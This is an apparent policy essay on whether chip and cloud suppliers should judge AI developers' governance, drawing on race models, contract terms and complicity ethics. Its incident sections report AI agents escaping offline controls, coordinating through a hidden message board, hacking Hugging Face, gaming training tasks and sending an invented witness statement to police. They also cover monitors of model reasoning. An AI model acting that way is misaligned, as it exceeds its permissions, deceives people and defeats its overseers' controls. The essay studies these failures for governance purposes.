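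Musk's wording about the right steps concerns how a developer behaves, so SpaceX could apply it before supplying anything. The right to reclaim the chips depends on what the AI does, so SpaceX could use it only after harm had occurred. If Anthropic dismissed its safety staff, nothing in Musk's wording would clearly let SpaceX take the chips back until one of Anthropic's models caused harm.

It is also unclear whether the condition exists outside Musk's posts. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release did not include it and that nobody has confirmed that the contract does. Anthropic did not mention it in its announcement. Publishing the contract would settle the question, but SpaceX argued to the SEC in June that it did not have to file the agreements because they were ordinary business and it did not depend on them.

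Musk has not said what would count as harm to humanity. Willison presumes Musk would decide this himself and calls the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The phrase could cover a model that helps someone start a pandemic, or one whose politics Musk dislikes. The second reading is plausible because three months before the deal he had called Anthropic "evil" and claimed it hated Western civilisation.

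Musk changed his mind after spending time with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they try to make Claude, its AI model, good for humanity. "No one set off my evil detector," he wrote, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Meeting a customer's senior staff is a sensible part of vetting it. But Musk's posts, as reported, don't mention any check of test results, the security of model weights, or who can stop a release, so a developer that wanted to satisfy him would not know what to change.

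Musk's verdict agrees with the AI Safety Index, which gives Anthropic the highest grade. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, got an F, and in the Grok image episode it failed to do what Musk asks of others. A supplier with a poor record can still be right about a customer, but SpaceX has shown little skill at judging AI risks. It also competes with Anthropic, so it could profit from judging Anthropic harshly.

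SpaceX had other motives for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* explains that Colossus 1 had capacity that Grok's users never filled, and that renting it out gave SpaceX revenue just before its listing. The deal also helped OpenAI's main competitor while Musk was suing OpenAI. He might have leased the data centre to Anthropic even if nobody there had impressed him.

SpaceX's conduct since then gives a little evidence of how it interprets its own condition. In its October filing, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI systems act with too much freedom. SpaceX did not reclaim chips during those months, and it agreed to supply many more. It may have considered the incidents and decided that they fell well short of harming humanity, which would be a defensible view, but it is equally possible that it never considered the question.

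Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of still existing in two years. He attributed the remaining risk more to Musk's record of changing his mind than to the provision itself.

### What Nvidia says and what it checks

In October 2026, Bloomberg asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said Nvidia would talk to the customer first, that "we don't run other people's companies", and that there is a limit to how far Nvidia will judge what others do with a general-purpose technology. He also thought current fears about AI safety were overdone.

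With those qualifications, the statement commits Nvidia to very little. The Czech technology site SMARTmania points out that Huang gave no criteria for recognising unsafe AI. A month earlier, he had said that the industry needs no new laws and that companies should work as fast as they can but not release products whose safety they doubt. That leaves the judgement to the developer, and a supplier has reason to distrust a developer with weak internal governance.

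Nvidia offers tools for controlling AI agents but does not require developers to use them as a condition of buying chips. In late September it introduced software that limits what agents may do, and a monitor, running on Nvidia's own chips, that is meant to isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. It has also promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing time over five years to study AI safety. Both the tools and the research may do some good, and even a developer with careless management can install a good monitor.

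Nvidia would find some developers hard to cut off, even if it were determined to do so. SpaceX owns the chips that Anthropic uses in Colossus 1, so Nvidia could only threaten to refuse SpaceX's next order. Anthropic also trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which Nvidia does not sell. Huang's threat would be more serious for a developer that buys its own Nvidia chips and needs more every year.

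Nvidia has been much stricter about where its chips go. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia, dropping more than half of the customers it had previously authorised. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*, says the aim is to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Nvidia's staff visit data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, with oversight from the Commerce Department, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown*. The checks focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Most of the rejected firms were "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and they may reapply after making changes.

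The report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If it is accurate, it shows that Nvidia can investigate its customers and turn away business when the US government presses it to. Nobody in government has pressed Nvidia to ask about safety. Its staff could do so on the same visits, but they would need different expertise to judge the answers.

### What cloud contracts forbid

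Cloud companies have long published rules for their customers. In 2025, the standard terms of the three largest providers dealt mainly with unlawful or abusive use.

| Provider | Forbidden uses include | When it may suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Illegal or fraudulent activity; encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm; attacks on computer systems | Immediately on notice, if the use is a security risk, could harm other customers or could expose Amazon to liability |
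| Google Cloud | Illegal activity; violating other people's legal rights; spreading malware | If the customer does not correct a violation within 24 hours of a request, or sooner in an emergency |
| Microsoft Azure | Breaking the law; violating other people's rights; unauthorised access; malware and spam | As far as reasonably necessary, usually after notice |

Suppose a developer rents chips from one of these companies to train a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer has no safety framework, tests nothing, and protects the weights badly, yet it is hard to find a rule in the table that it has broken. Amazon's phrase "other serious harm" is the broadest, but the rule is against threatening or encouraging such harm, which careless training doesn't do. The provider would have clearer grounds to act once somebody used the model to commit a crime.

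All three companies have further rules for AI. Amazon, for example, requires customers who use its AI services for decisions with serious consequences to assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight. This is much closer to a demand for internal governance. But these rules mainly cover customers who use AI products the cloud company provides, such as a ready-made chatbot model. They mostly don't apply to a developer that rents bare chips to train its own model.

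The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which may be stricter than the standard terms. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes standards for responsible AI, so a cloud company can obtain such a promise. When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, it also listed its large agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, and with the data-centre company Fluidstack, and mentioned no safety condition in any of them. This is weak evidence that the agreements contain none, because companies rarely describe such terms in a product announcement. Anthropic did say that it looks for democratic government, suitable laws and a secure supply chain in the places where it adds capacity.

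### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defense. The unit was a cloud customer, not an AI developer like Anthropic, but the case shows how a supplier enforces its terms.

That August, the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited such use, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. In May, after an earlier review, it had announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

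On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

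Microsoft then disabled specific storage and AI services for the unit. It kept its other business with the ministry and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A supplier can therefore withdraw only the services that cause harm, which disrupts both sides less than ending the whole relationship.

Microsoft had the records it needed to detect the surveillance all along, but it looked in the right place only after journalists had told it what to look for. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft therefore probably did not stop the surveillance by ending its own involvement.

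Employees had also protested for months against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. A developer with weak governance may not attract such attention, because a missing safety procedure has no identifiable victims until something goes wrong.

### Why suppliers seldom ask for more

A supplier that cuts off a large developer loses a lot of money. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That was about $5 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue. By November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*.

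SpaceX told the SEC in June that AI computing power was so scarce that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. If so, it could demand more from Anthropic. But SpaceX had a reason to say this, because admitting that it depended on Anthropic would have weakened its case for keeping the contracts private. It also made the claim before the deal was enlarged, and finding another customer for $3.1 billion worth of capacity a month would be harder.

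A sudden end to the supply would also hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is ready to replace it. This gives SpaceX leverage over Anthropic, though a threat to use it may not be credible.

Other suppliers have invested in the developers they supply. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon holds roughly 9 per cent of the company, a stake that would be worth about $81 billion at the valuation of about $900 billion expected in May.

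Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. All three sell access to Claude through their clouds and keep a fee. If Amazon cut Anthropic off over safety, it would risk this cloud revenue, its fees and the value of its shares in Anthropic.

As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon has some reason to want good governance there, because a disaster at Anthropic would hurt Amazon too. But Anthropic's strategic partners have little formal power as shareholders to demand stronger controls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". An independent trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. This protects Anthropic from suppliers who might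 want it to release models faster, but a supplier who wants more caution has to ask for it in a contract.

Competition law is another obstacle to refusing a developer. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that its ties to them have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, but a dominant supplier that refuses a rival may have to show that it was not trying to weaken the competition. The legal risk is greater if competing suppliers agree to refuse the same customer. Their refusal would be much more effective than one company's, but it may be an illegal boycott. A refusal would be easier to defend if it were based on a clear safety standard written by someone other than the suppliers, rather than on one person's opinion of what harms humanity.

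Suppliers also see too little to judge how a developer governs itself. To find out whether anyone at Anthropic tested a model, or whether managers took account of the results, Amazon would need access to internal documents, staff and perhaps unreleased models. Anthropic has good reason to refuse such access to a company that builds competing models, and it already warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms. A supplier that is also a rival may therefore be the worst placed to inspect a developer, even when it has the most power to stop the supply.

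## Does more compute make weak governance more dangerous?

More compute probably makes weak governance more dangerous in most cases, which gives suppliers more reason to care how a developer governs itself. It lets the developer make larger and more frequent mistakes, and having more chips doesn't in itself make the developer more careful. But developers can also use compute for precautions, and in mathematical models of AI races, more compute can either increase or reduce the danger.

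### From chips to harm

A developer with more chips can train a more capable model, and careless handling of a capable model does more damage. If a developer accidentally leaves a weak model connected to the internet during a test, probably nothing happens. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other developers' models would soon have comparable abilities.

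Chips also run models after training. A developer with more chips can run more copies at once or let each copy work longer on a problem. With more runs, a rare failure is more likely to happen at least once. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs on average, the chance of this happening is about 10 per cent over 1,000 runs and close to 100 per cent over 100,000. Longer runs can also be riskier. The agents that drove the Hugging Face attack used an unusually large amount of computation on their tasks, and OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. The agents also shared their work and computing power across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

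Third, a developer with plenty of compute can build and train things faster than its staff can check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. By spring 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Staff had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

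More compute also makes a developer a more attractive target for thieves, since stealing a model's weights spares them the cost of training it. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work. A developer with weaker governance might not have noticed the problem, or might have put new products first.

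Supplying one developer also puts pressure on the others. A careful company that sees a careless one catching up may shorten its own tests to stay ahead. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training and slowed some releases, but neither had stopped. Anthropic called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. A company worried about losing ground by slowing down alone would be expected to make such a call, though making one also requires little sacrifice.

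### A lead that pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a simple game. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = capability + 1 − safety

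The original paper scores each team by its capability minus its safety, which ranks the teams in the same order. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, the teams are fully hostile, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

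Suppose two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, it scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.5. The runner-up can match that only by taking no precautions, which would make its AI certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, its score would fall to 1.4, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.1. The runner-up would prefer that small chance of success to letting its enemy win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to compete is therefore 0.3.

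If a supplier sells the runner-up enough chips to raise its capability to 0.7, the leader is only 0.1 ahead and can set its safety no higher than 0.1 without losing the race. The probability of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent, although neither team cares less about safety than before.

The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

To win, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to the leader's safety minus the lead. If it holds back, its expected value is the leader's safety times 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader is secure as long as holding back is worth at least as much to the runner-up as winning. Less hostile teams can therefore be much safer. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader in the example could maintain a safety of 0.6 before the chip sale but only 0.2 after it.

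In this game, a close race creates the danger, whichever team receives the chips. Extra chips make the race safer if they go to the leader, which can use all of its extra capability for precautions. If they go to the runner-up, the race becomes more dangerous until that team catches up. If the runner-up's capability rose to 1.1, it would be 0.3 ahead and could take the same precautions as the old leader.

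A supplier can also do harm by equipping a new competitor. If teams' capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and everyone can see them, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at two-thirds for two fully hostile teams and three-quarters for three. If no team knew any capabilities, including its own, the chance for two teams would be one half. Public announcements of chip deals might therefore make a race more dangerous by showing rivals how close they are. But the model leaves out regulators and outside inspectors, who need the same information.

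### When cheaper compute makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues simply assign each team a capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the purchase of compute itself. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

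The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. A and B describe how productive the developer is at each. The important number is θ, which determines how much harder it is to keep a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is zero, better performance has no effect on safety. θ can be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, such as driverless cars.

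Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

Jensen and colleagues could not find a formula for the developers' best strategies, so they used a computer to search for them. It started with a guess, then repeatedly worked out each developer's best reply to the others until no developer wanted to change its strategy. Their findings are patterns that held up in these calculations, and most have no general proof.

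For identical developers, they found that more expensive compute makes a race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is less. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer receives four times as much compute and divides it in the same proportions. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double its safety odds, but the better performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel out.

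The same arithmetic applies to weak governance if weak governance means a low A, so that the developer gets little safety for what it spends. In the table, the well-governed developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster before it receives the extra compute, and the badly governed one has a 50 per cent chance.

| θ | Well-governed developer, after four times the compute | Badly governed developer, after four times the compute |
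|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 67% |

If safety gets much harder as performance improves, the same chips add 17 percentage points to the badly governed developer's risk and less than 5 to the better-governed developer's. If safety doesn't get harder, the badly governed developer also gains the most from extra compute. A supplier therefore needs some idea of how much harder safety gets as performance improves (θ), which nobody has measured for today's leading models.

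Jensen and colleagues thought a significant trade-off between safety and performance was probably the more likely case. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment gave this some support, reporting that more advanced models are harder to monitor and to stop from cheating in training. But in a simulated test in the same assessment, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 committed a severely harmful action roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had changed its training in between, so a developer that works on the problem can apparently make some progress against the trend.

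### Supplying the more careful developer

A supplier might try to avoid the problem by giving cheaper chips to the more careful developer, but Jensen and colleagues found that this could backfire. They tested a careful developer that correctly estimated how hard safety is to achieve against a rival that thought it was easier. In each run, one of the two paid half price for compute. When the rival was wildly overconfident, it was safer to give the discount to the careful developer. When their views were closer, it was sometimes safer to give it to the overconfident rival.

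This result seems odd because it means helping the developer that takes safety less seriously. For a similar case, where the careful developer fears a disaster more, the paper explains that this developer won't cut many corners even when it is behind. Its rival will, so easing the pressure on the rival can reduce risk more. Anthropic's C+ on the AI Safety Index is not far above OpenAI's C. If the grades reflect a modest difference in care, a supplier that favours Anthropic for that reason can't be sure it is making the race safer.

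Even the result for a large difference holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found that when every competitor can cause one, helping the much more careful developer is not always the safer choice. The Hugging Face attack fits this second case better, since most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI had not released and did not intend to.

Jensen and colleagues also found that, when the trade-off is significant, discounts that narrow the gap between developers' capabilities encourage them to cut corners. This agrees with the earlier game, and both models give a supplier a reason to hesitate before helping a developer catch up, even one with average governance.

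### What the models leave out

Both models treat a developer as one rational decision-maker that chooses a level of safety and gets it. Real developers with weak governance often get less safety than their managers think they chose, because staff ignore a warning or nobody applies the controls. A low A captures some of this, but it doesn't show which part of the organisation failed or whether a supplier could get it fixed. It also doesn't capture how a developer might waste a lead. The leader in the game by Armstrong and colleagues always uses its lead to take precautions, while a real one might use it to develop a new product.

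The modeled race also happens only once, so nobody can learn from a near miss and no government can step in after a small disaster. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers can't join or leave the race, but in practice refusing chips to a developer might force it out. Neither model includes theft or criminal misuse.

Jensen and colleagues suggested that later work should examine suppliers who offer cheaper compute in return for a commitment to safety. The supplier in their study can change only the price, so their results don't show what happens when a developer has to do something to earn the discount.

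### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence of how developers with published safety frameworks behave when their models become highly capable. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are three of the four highest-rated companies in the AI Safety Index.

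In all four Anthropic cases, an outside partner built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the prompts told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It also said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in a later assessment it also blamed the models for ignoring evidence that their targets were real and for taking harmful actions to finish a task.

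Anthropic found smaller problems when it looked further. On 9 October it disclosed that Claude models had, among other things, submitted forms on real websites and got around access restrictions, according to the Japanese news report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* from ITmedia. One model sent an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system treated it as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minor, but it cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

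These cases show that a published framework and a relatively good rating don't prevent a serious failure of control, but not that careful developers are as dangerous as careless ones. The companies that reported incidents had some of the most capable models and searched their records for incidents. A developer with weaker governance may have had similar incidents and either missed them or not reported them.

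### What failed inside OpenAI

The OpenAI case is the most detailed public example of internal controls failing at a developer with very large computing resources. Staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to which agents meant to work separately could post and read information. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, Axios reported.

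By 4 July the agents had caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service, and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

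About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board and roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cited an investigation by METR, an AI research institute.

OpenAI already had controls that could have helped. It used monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in question. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also left out the safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later test, a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These estimates may be too favourable, because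 they come from OpenAI, which already knew what the monitors had to catch when it built the current version.

Training had made matters worse, because OpenAI's system had in some cases rewarded models for solving tasks by breaking out of the limits set for them. The company also tested them on problems they seemed unable to solve. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

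OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are basic parts of internal governance, and a company training some of the world's most capable models should have had them earlier.

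Outsiders have a limited view of what went wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This period excludes the warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging the company's governance. By contrast, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to records from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

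The law may not fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model behind most of the attack was never on the market. A developer with a lot of compute and weak governance could therefore have its worst incidents with unreleased models, which the reporting rules don't cover.

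### Compute for safety and compute for use

Safety work needs compute too, so withholding chips can make a developer more dangerous. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic checked for others by searching about 481 million records and having Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which were too many for people to read. Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks to find out how cheating in training affects a model's behaviour. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than the version without this training did. A small laboratory might not be able to afford such an experiment.

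OpenAI had effective monitors and ample computing power, and it still ran the dangerous tests without the monitors. More chips would not have changed that decision. The argument for supplying compute for safety work is strong when a developer has competent staff who lack it, but much weaker when the developer has compute and doesn't use it for safety. A supplier often can't tell which is the case.

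Another reply is that running a model is less dangerous than training one, because using new chips to serve more customers does not by itself create a more capable model. OpenAI's public safeguards also appear to have been far better than those in its internal tests, so supplying chips for a well-protected public service may add fairly little risk.

However, the distinction is hard to rely on. A developer that receives chips to serve its customers can move its older chips to training. The Hugging Face agents were taking tests when they attacked, so running a model without enough protection was dangerous by itself. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable models whenever they run with access to tools, as well as in training and testing.

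### Concentrating the supply

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the safest outcome comes from a very large subsidy for a single developer. As that developer's price for compute approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its compute on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy, however, can reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggested encouraging teams to merge.

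A supplier that followed this advice would give one company control of the most capable AI. Only accidents count as disasters in the models, so a company that used a perfectly reliable AI to dominate its customers or a government would be a success. If the company's governance later got worse, its customers would have no alternative, and the supplier would find it much harder to cut off the company's computing power.

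The favoured developer also probably would not relax. Jensen and colleagues concede that their result may not hold if a developer values performance for its own sake, and not just as a way to beat its rivals. Most companies can earn more from a better model even without competitors. If the favoured developer has weak governance, it may have nobody with the authority to insist that the extra compute go to safety.

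Spreading compute among many developers also carries a risk, because any one of them could cause a disaster. If each of five developers independently has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all five do is only 77 per cent. Someone who mainly fears accidents will therefore accept more concentration than someone who mainly fears the abuse of power. Refusing to supply a particularly careless developer is easier to defend on both counts than favouring a single developer, because it removes one of the larger risks and can still leave several companies competing.

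## Is a supplier responsible for what a developer does?

When a careless developer releases a dangerous model, the company that sold it chips may have helped, even though it didn't release the model itself. Moral philosophers use the term "complicity" for helping with someone else's wrong. They mostly had wars, torture and arms sales in mind, so the idea needs some adjustment to apply to compute.

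### What makes a supplier complicit?

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a low threshold. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. In their view, people are complicit if three conditions hold:

- They contribute to another person's wrong, neither involuntarily nor by accident.
- They know that they are contributing, or are to blame for not knowing.
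- They know that the other person is doing wrong, or are to blame for not knowing.

A supplier that only wants to be paid can still be complicit in a developer's wrongdoing, though sharing the developer's purpose makes its complicity worse. Lepora and Goodin disagree here with the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that complicity requires an intention to take part in a joint action.

People are to blame for not knowing something if they could and should have found it out. A supplier therefore can't avoid blame by never asking how a customer handles risk.

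Complicity in this sense means having "a case to answer", and a complicit person may have a good answer. A 2013 review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

The conditions assume that the developer does something wrong. A careless developer usually intends no harm, but exposing people to serious danger without a good reason is normally wrong even if nothing happens. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the contributor could reasonably have expected when making it, so a supplier's responsibility doesn't depend on whether a disaster follows.

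An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their account of how much blame a contributor deserves as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor who acted involuntarily or had no way of knowing has zero responsibility and so deserves no blame. Badness refers to the wrong itself. Nobody can measure these factors on a common scale, so the formula mainly shows how they interact. For example, a small contribution to a catastrophe can deserve more blame than a large contribution to a minor wrong. Most suppliers share no wrongful purpose with their customers, but a supplier that had invested in a developer and pressed it to launch before finishing its tests would come close to sharing one.

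The size of a contribution to a wrong depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. This is the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, that need the contributor's help. If a supplier thinks a careless developer has a 70 per cent chance of finding the same chips elsewhere, the supplier's centrality is about 0.3. A contribution also counts for more if nobody can reverse it, or if it comes shortly before the harm in the chain of events.

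Lepora and Goodin's cases come mainly from humanitarian work and criminal law. Extending their factors to compute gives roughly this:

| Supplier | What it can know | How essential it is | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer's identity, its public record and its answers to questions | Very, if chips are scarce and the seller is Nvidia; much less for a small reseller | Far from the harm, but almost irreversible |
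| Cloud provider | The same, plus how much the customer uses and when | Depends on spare capacity elsewhere | Close to the harm and easy to reverse |
| Licensing state | The same as a seller, plus intelligence reports and whatever it makes applicants disclose | Very, if it controls most of the supply | Far from the harm; it can refuse later licences |

The cloud provider has the weakest excuse, because it supplies computing power continuously. If it learns that a customer has been faking safety tests and keeps serving that customer, it contributes knowingly from then on. A chip seller that learns the same thing two years after delivery can do little about those chips, so its responsibility depends mostly on what it asked before the sale. The state supplies no chips itself, but its refusal to allow a sale binds every seller under its jurisdiction, which makes it harder to get around than a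 single company's refusal.

### Would someone else supply the chips?

In 2014, Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), calls this the inconsequence argument. A chip supplier could likewise argue that a developer it refused would buy from a rival.

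Philosophers have taken the argument seriously since Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which discusses arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. Glover thinks the argument sometimes succeeds, but much less often than people who use it believe.

A supplier that contributes only a little to a harm still contributes to it. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person has caused a fraction of it. A cloud company that provides a hundredth of a developer's compute would then be responsible for about a hundredth of the resulting harm.

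He makes an exception for sharp thresholds. In an election, for example, an extra vote changes the result only if it is decisive. Compute is mostly a matter of degree, because a developer with fewer chips can usually still train a smaller model or train more slowly.

*Substitution is often partial.* Christensen points out that to show a buyer could go elsewhere, an exporter would have to know how much the buyer wants and when, what rivals can deliver by then and at what price, and whether their governments might stop them. A chip supplier rarely knows all this. The Straits Times reports Huang as saying that demand for AI infrastructure will exceed the supply of components for years. If he is right, Nvidia can hardly claim that a developer it refused would quickly find replacements, because rivals' chips would probably already have buyers. Chinese developers have found ways around American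 controls, but apparently not enough to replace everything they were denied.

Competition lowers prices, as Christensen points out in The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*. If a second supplier's offer brings the price down by a tenth, a developer with a fixed budget can buy about 11 per cent more chips. The second supplier therefore makes a difference even if the developer would otherwise have bought from the first.

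A developer that needs three months to find another data centre may use that time to finish its safety tests. But it may also skip the tests to catch up, so a supplier can't count on the delay to improve safety.

*The chips have other uses.* Glover's scientist could have done useful research instead of working on weapons. Likewise, a supplier that turns away a careless developer can offer the capacity to a more careful one, and during a shortage it would have little trouble finding a customer.

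*Refusal sets a precedent.* Glover describes "spirals", in which one person's choice influences others, who influence still more people. He adds that a famous person's refusal counts for more than an unknown one's. A public refusal by Nvidia or Microsoft might change what other suppliers consider normal, but hardly anyone would notice a refusal by a small cloud company. Christensen also objects to treating other suppliers' intentions as fixed. Britain, for example, could have asked the United States not to sell tear gas to Hong Kong either. Governments can make such requests more freely than companies bound by competition law.

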